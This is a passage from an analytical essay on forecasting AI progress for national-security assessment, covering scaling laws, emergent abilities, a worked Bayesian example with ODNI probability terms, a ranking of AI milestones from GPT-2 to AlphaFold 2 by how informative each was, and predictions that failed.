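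The AI milestones ahead of schedule are in writing and mathematics. Folding laundry, a physical task, and playing Angry Birds, a simple video game, are behind schedule. An analyst who concluded that all of AI was ahead of schedule would have been wrong about a good part of it.

### Why error was predictable and abilities were not

The scaling laws forecast one quantity, a model's average error in predicting text. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic explained why such a forecast leaves much about a model uncertain. Some of them had helped write the scaling-laws and GPT-3 papers at OpenAI.

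A language model's average error covers every kind of text in the test, from recipes to legal contracts. Any one skill affects only a tiny part of that average, so a model can acquire the skill suddenly while its average error keeps falling smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, since the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day.

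Three-digit addition was a clear example of an ability that improved suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Gopher, a language model DeepMind announced in December 2021, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full model scored 60 per cent.

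Part of the jump in addition may come from the marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. As an illustration, if a model gets each of three digits right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q³. A score of 8 per cent then corresponds to a q of about 43 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent to about 93, so the score rises tenfold while per-digit accuracy roughly doubles. A forecaster who had scored individual digits would have been less surprised by the jump, but only if they had thought to test addition.

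Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might be asked to do, so developers could sell a system without knowing most of what it could do. Ganguli and colleagues describe how the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and how players then steered it into talking about anything they liked.

An analyst could still have forecast from the smooth curve that more laboratories would probably build larger models, because a laboratory takes less risk in paying for one when it can calculate roughly how much better it will be. By early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues listed large language models from several companies and countries.

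Early criticism of GPT-3 gave an analyst little reason to expect progress to stop. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that it was essentially a bigger GPT-2, which was true and the most informative fact about it. Marcus and Davis were right that it made foolish mistakes, but mistakes in one model are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger when error has fallen steadily with size. Altman called the hype excessive, but in the same message he said GPT-3 was only a very early glimpse of what AI would do.

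In 2020 a careful analyst could have written that larger language models would probably gain new abilities within a few years, and that nobody could predict which ones. This forecast would have been too vague to give much help to an official planning defences against machine-written malware, but the public assessments contained nothing like it.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented figures can illustrate how far a single result should have changed an analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst in early 2020 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that general-purpose AI will matter for national security within five years. That is a plausible starting point, because researchers in 2016 had given the same probability to machines outperforming people at everything by 2025, which is a much more demanding outcome.

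Evidence should move the analyst according to how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. A result like GPT-3 might have a 60 per cent chance of appearing by mid-2020 in a world where general-purpose AI is about to matter, and a 20 per cent chance in a world where it is not. It is then three times likelier in the first world. A win at a video game might have chances of 50 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 1.25, because researchers expected such wins before long in either world. The analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio:

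GPT-3-like result: (10/90) × 3 = 30/90, or a probability of 25%

Game win: (10/90) × 1.25 = 12.5/90, or a probability of about 12%

The first result makes the analyst two and a half times as confident, while the second has almost no effect. Three independent game wins would raise the analyst's confidence only to about 18 per cent, and AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were too similar to count as fully independent evidence.

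ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, gives American intelligence agencies seven official terms for such figures and defines the range of probability each covers.

| Term | Probability | The illustrative analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10% at the start; 12% after a game win |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25% after a GPT-3-like result |
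| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

The analyst's wording stays the same after the game win, but changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" after the GPT-3-like result. The change of belief is substantial and well reasoned, but a reader comparing two editions of the document could easily miss the one-word difference.

An analyst who raised the probability that AI matters from 10 to 25 per cent would not change a document that reports only what is likely, since the subject would stay out of both editions. To include it, an analyst starting at 10 per cent would need evidence 11 times likelier if AI matters than if it doesn't. The public threat assessments are short and deal mainly with what adversaries are doing or will probably do. Analysts could therefore have left out GPT-3 because they never noticed it, or because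 they noticed it and sensibly raised their estimate only to 25 per cent.

However, the ODNI directive only partly excuses the assessors. It tells analysts to consider alternatives to their main judgement, especially "when low probability events could produce high-impact results", and to name signs that those alternatives are becoming more or less likely. It also requires them to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, although recurrent products need not mention judgements that have stayed the same. An analyst who put the probability at 25 per cent could have followed these rules by writing two sentences on general-purpose AI and naming a sign to watch for, such as a model ten times the size of GPT-3.

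Analysts may not follow the scale closely. A contributor to The Cipher Brief wrote that analysts seldom use it because it is cumbersome, and that the best analysis often reaches a customer by email or telephone. The same writer had also sat through debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". If these habits were common, somebody may have passed on a changed view of GPT-3 in conversation, without leaving a record for historians.

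The agencies had tried to attach numbers to words long before. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, recalled a 1951 paper that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their odds ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against. Analysts can thus disagree or change their minds while the wording of an assessment stays the same.

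The calculation depends heavily on the ratio of three, which a sceptic could reject. With a ratio of 1.5, the analyst would reach only 14 per cent and keep the original wording, which changes only if the ratio is above 2.25. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had in effect treated GPT-3 as weak evidence about human-level AI, since their forecast date for it had hardly moved. But an AI system can matter for security long before it can do everything that people do, and GPT-3 was better evidence about that earlier event.

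Even a small change in an assessment's wording can justify a change in what an agency does. Under the earlier rule for false alarms, a warning at 25 per cent is worth giving if a missed danger would be more than three times as bad as a false alarm. At 10 per cent, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. The analyst could have defended assigning a colleague to follow language models while still describing the danger as unlikely.

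It is hard to say whether the illustrative event happened, because that depends on what "matter" means. By 2025 general-purpose AI had entered the threat assessments and American officials were worrying about DeepSeek, which would be enough under a loose definition. Under a strict one, the event would not have happened if Pruet and colleagues were right in early 2026 that nobody had yet used AI to change the foundations of national power. Either way, one outcome could not show whether 25 per cent had been the right figure.

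### How informative each result was

The table ranks the results by how much an analyst could have learned from each about later systems, using the state of the field in 2026 as a rough check. The most informative come first.

| Result | What an analyst could reasonably conclude in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Larger models trained in the same way gain abilities that nobody trained them for | Large models trained to predict text are the mainstream of AI |
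| GPT-2 | One text predictor can attempt many tasks, mostly badly | Direct ancestor of GPT-3 |
| OpenAI Five | More compute can take an existing method a long way, given a simulator and a score | Reinforcement learning is a standard step in training language models |
| AlphaFold 2 | AI can solve a major scientific problem that has good public data and a clear test | In daily use by biologists; no general-purpose successor |
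| AlphaZero | One method can master several games from their rules | Useful in specialised work such as mathematical proof |
| AlphaStar | Imitation followed by reinforcement learning can cope with hidden information | No widely used successor |

GPT-2 ranks below GPT-3 because a single model could not show a trend. In February 2019, an analyst could have seen it as a curiosity. By May 2020, there were two models of similar design, the second about a hundred times the size of the first, and a published formula relating such models' error to their size.

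The middle of the list is debatable. OpenAI Five ranks above AlphaZero partly because OpenAI trained it with a general-purpose algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, that it reused in 2022 to teach language models to follow instructions. DeepMind also reused AlphaZero's method, combining it with a language model in 2024 to build AlphaProof, which helped to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

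The ranking would differ with less weight on what people could have known at the time. AlphaStar first imitated people and then improved through reinforcement learning, the same two stages developers use to train chatbots. The resemblance is easy to see in 2026, but in 2020 nothing distinguished this training method from dozens of the program's other features. AlphaFold 2 would come first if the results were ranked by how useful they were in themselves.

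### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

A list of six successes makes the future look more predictable than it was. In October 2019, the month that AlphaStar's full results appeared, OpenAI showed a robotic hand solving a Rubik's cube. The hand was trained with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI Five was, and it also impressed the press. By the summer of 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, saying that it could make faster progress elsewhere. An analyst who raised the alarm after every impressive demonstration would also have raised it about the hand.

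Driverless cars disappointed more people. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Researchers were also too hopeful about household robots, as the laundry forecasts show.

Outside AI, forecasters also err by being too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate technology, and an analyst could not correct their forecasts by making every predicted date earlier.

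An analyst could have told some of the disappointments apart from GPT-3 at the time. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a curve relating spending on language models to their performance, and GPT-3 then showed new abilities at a much larger size. Nobody had such a curve for robots that folded clothes. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the existing trend, but trends can break, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributed the result partly to questions about things that change slowly.
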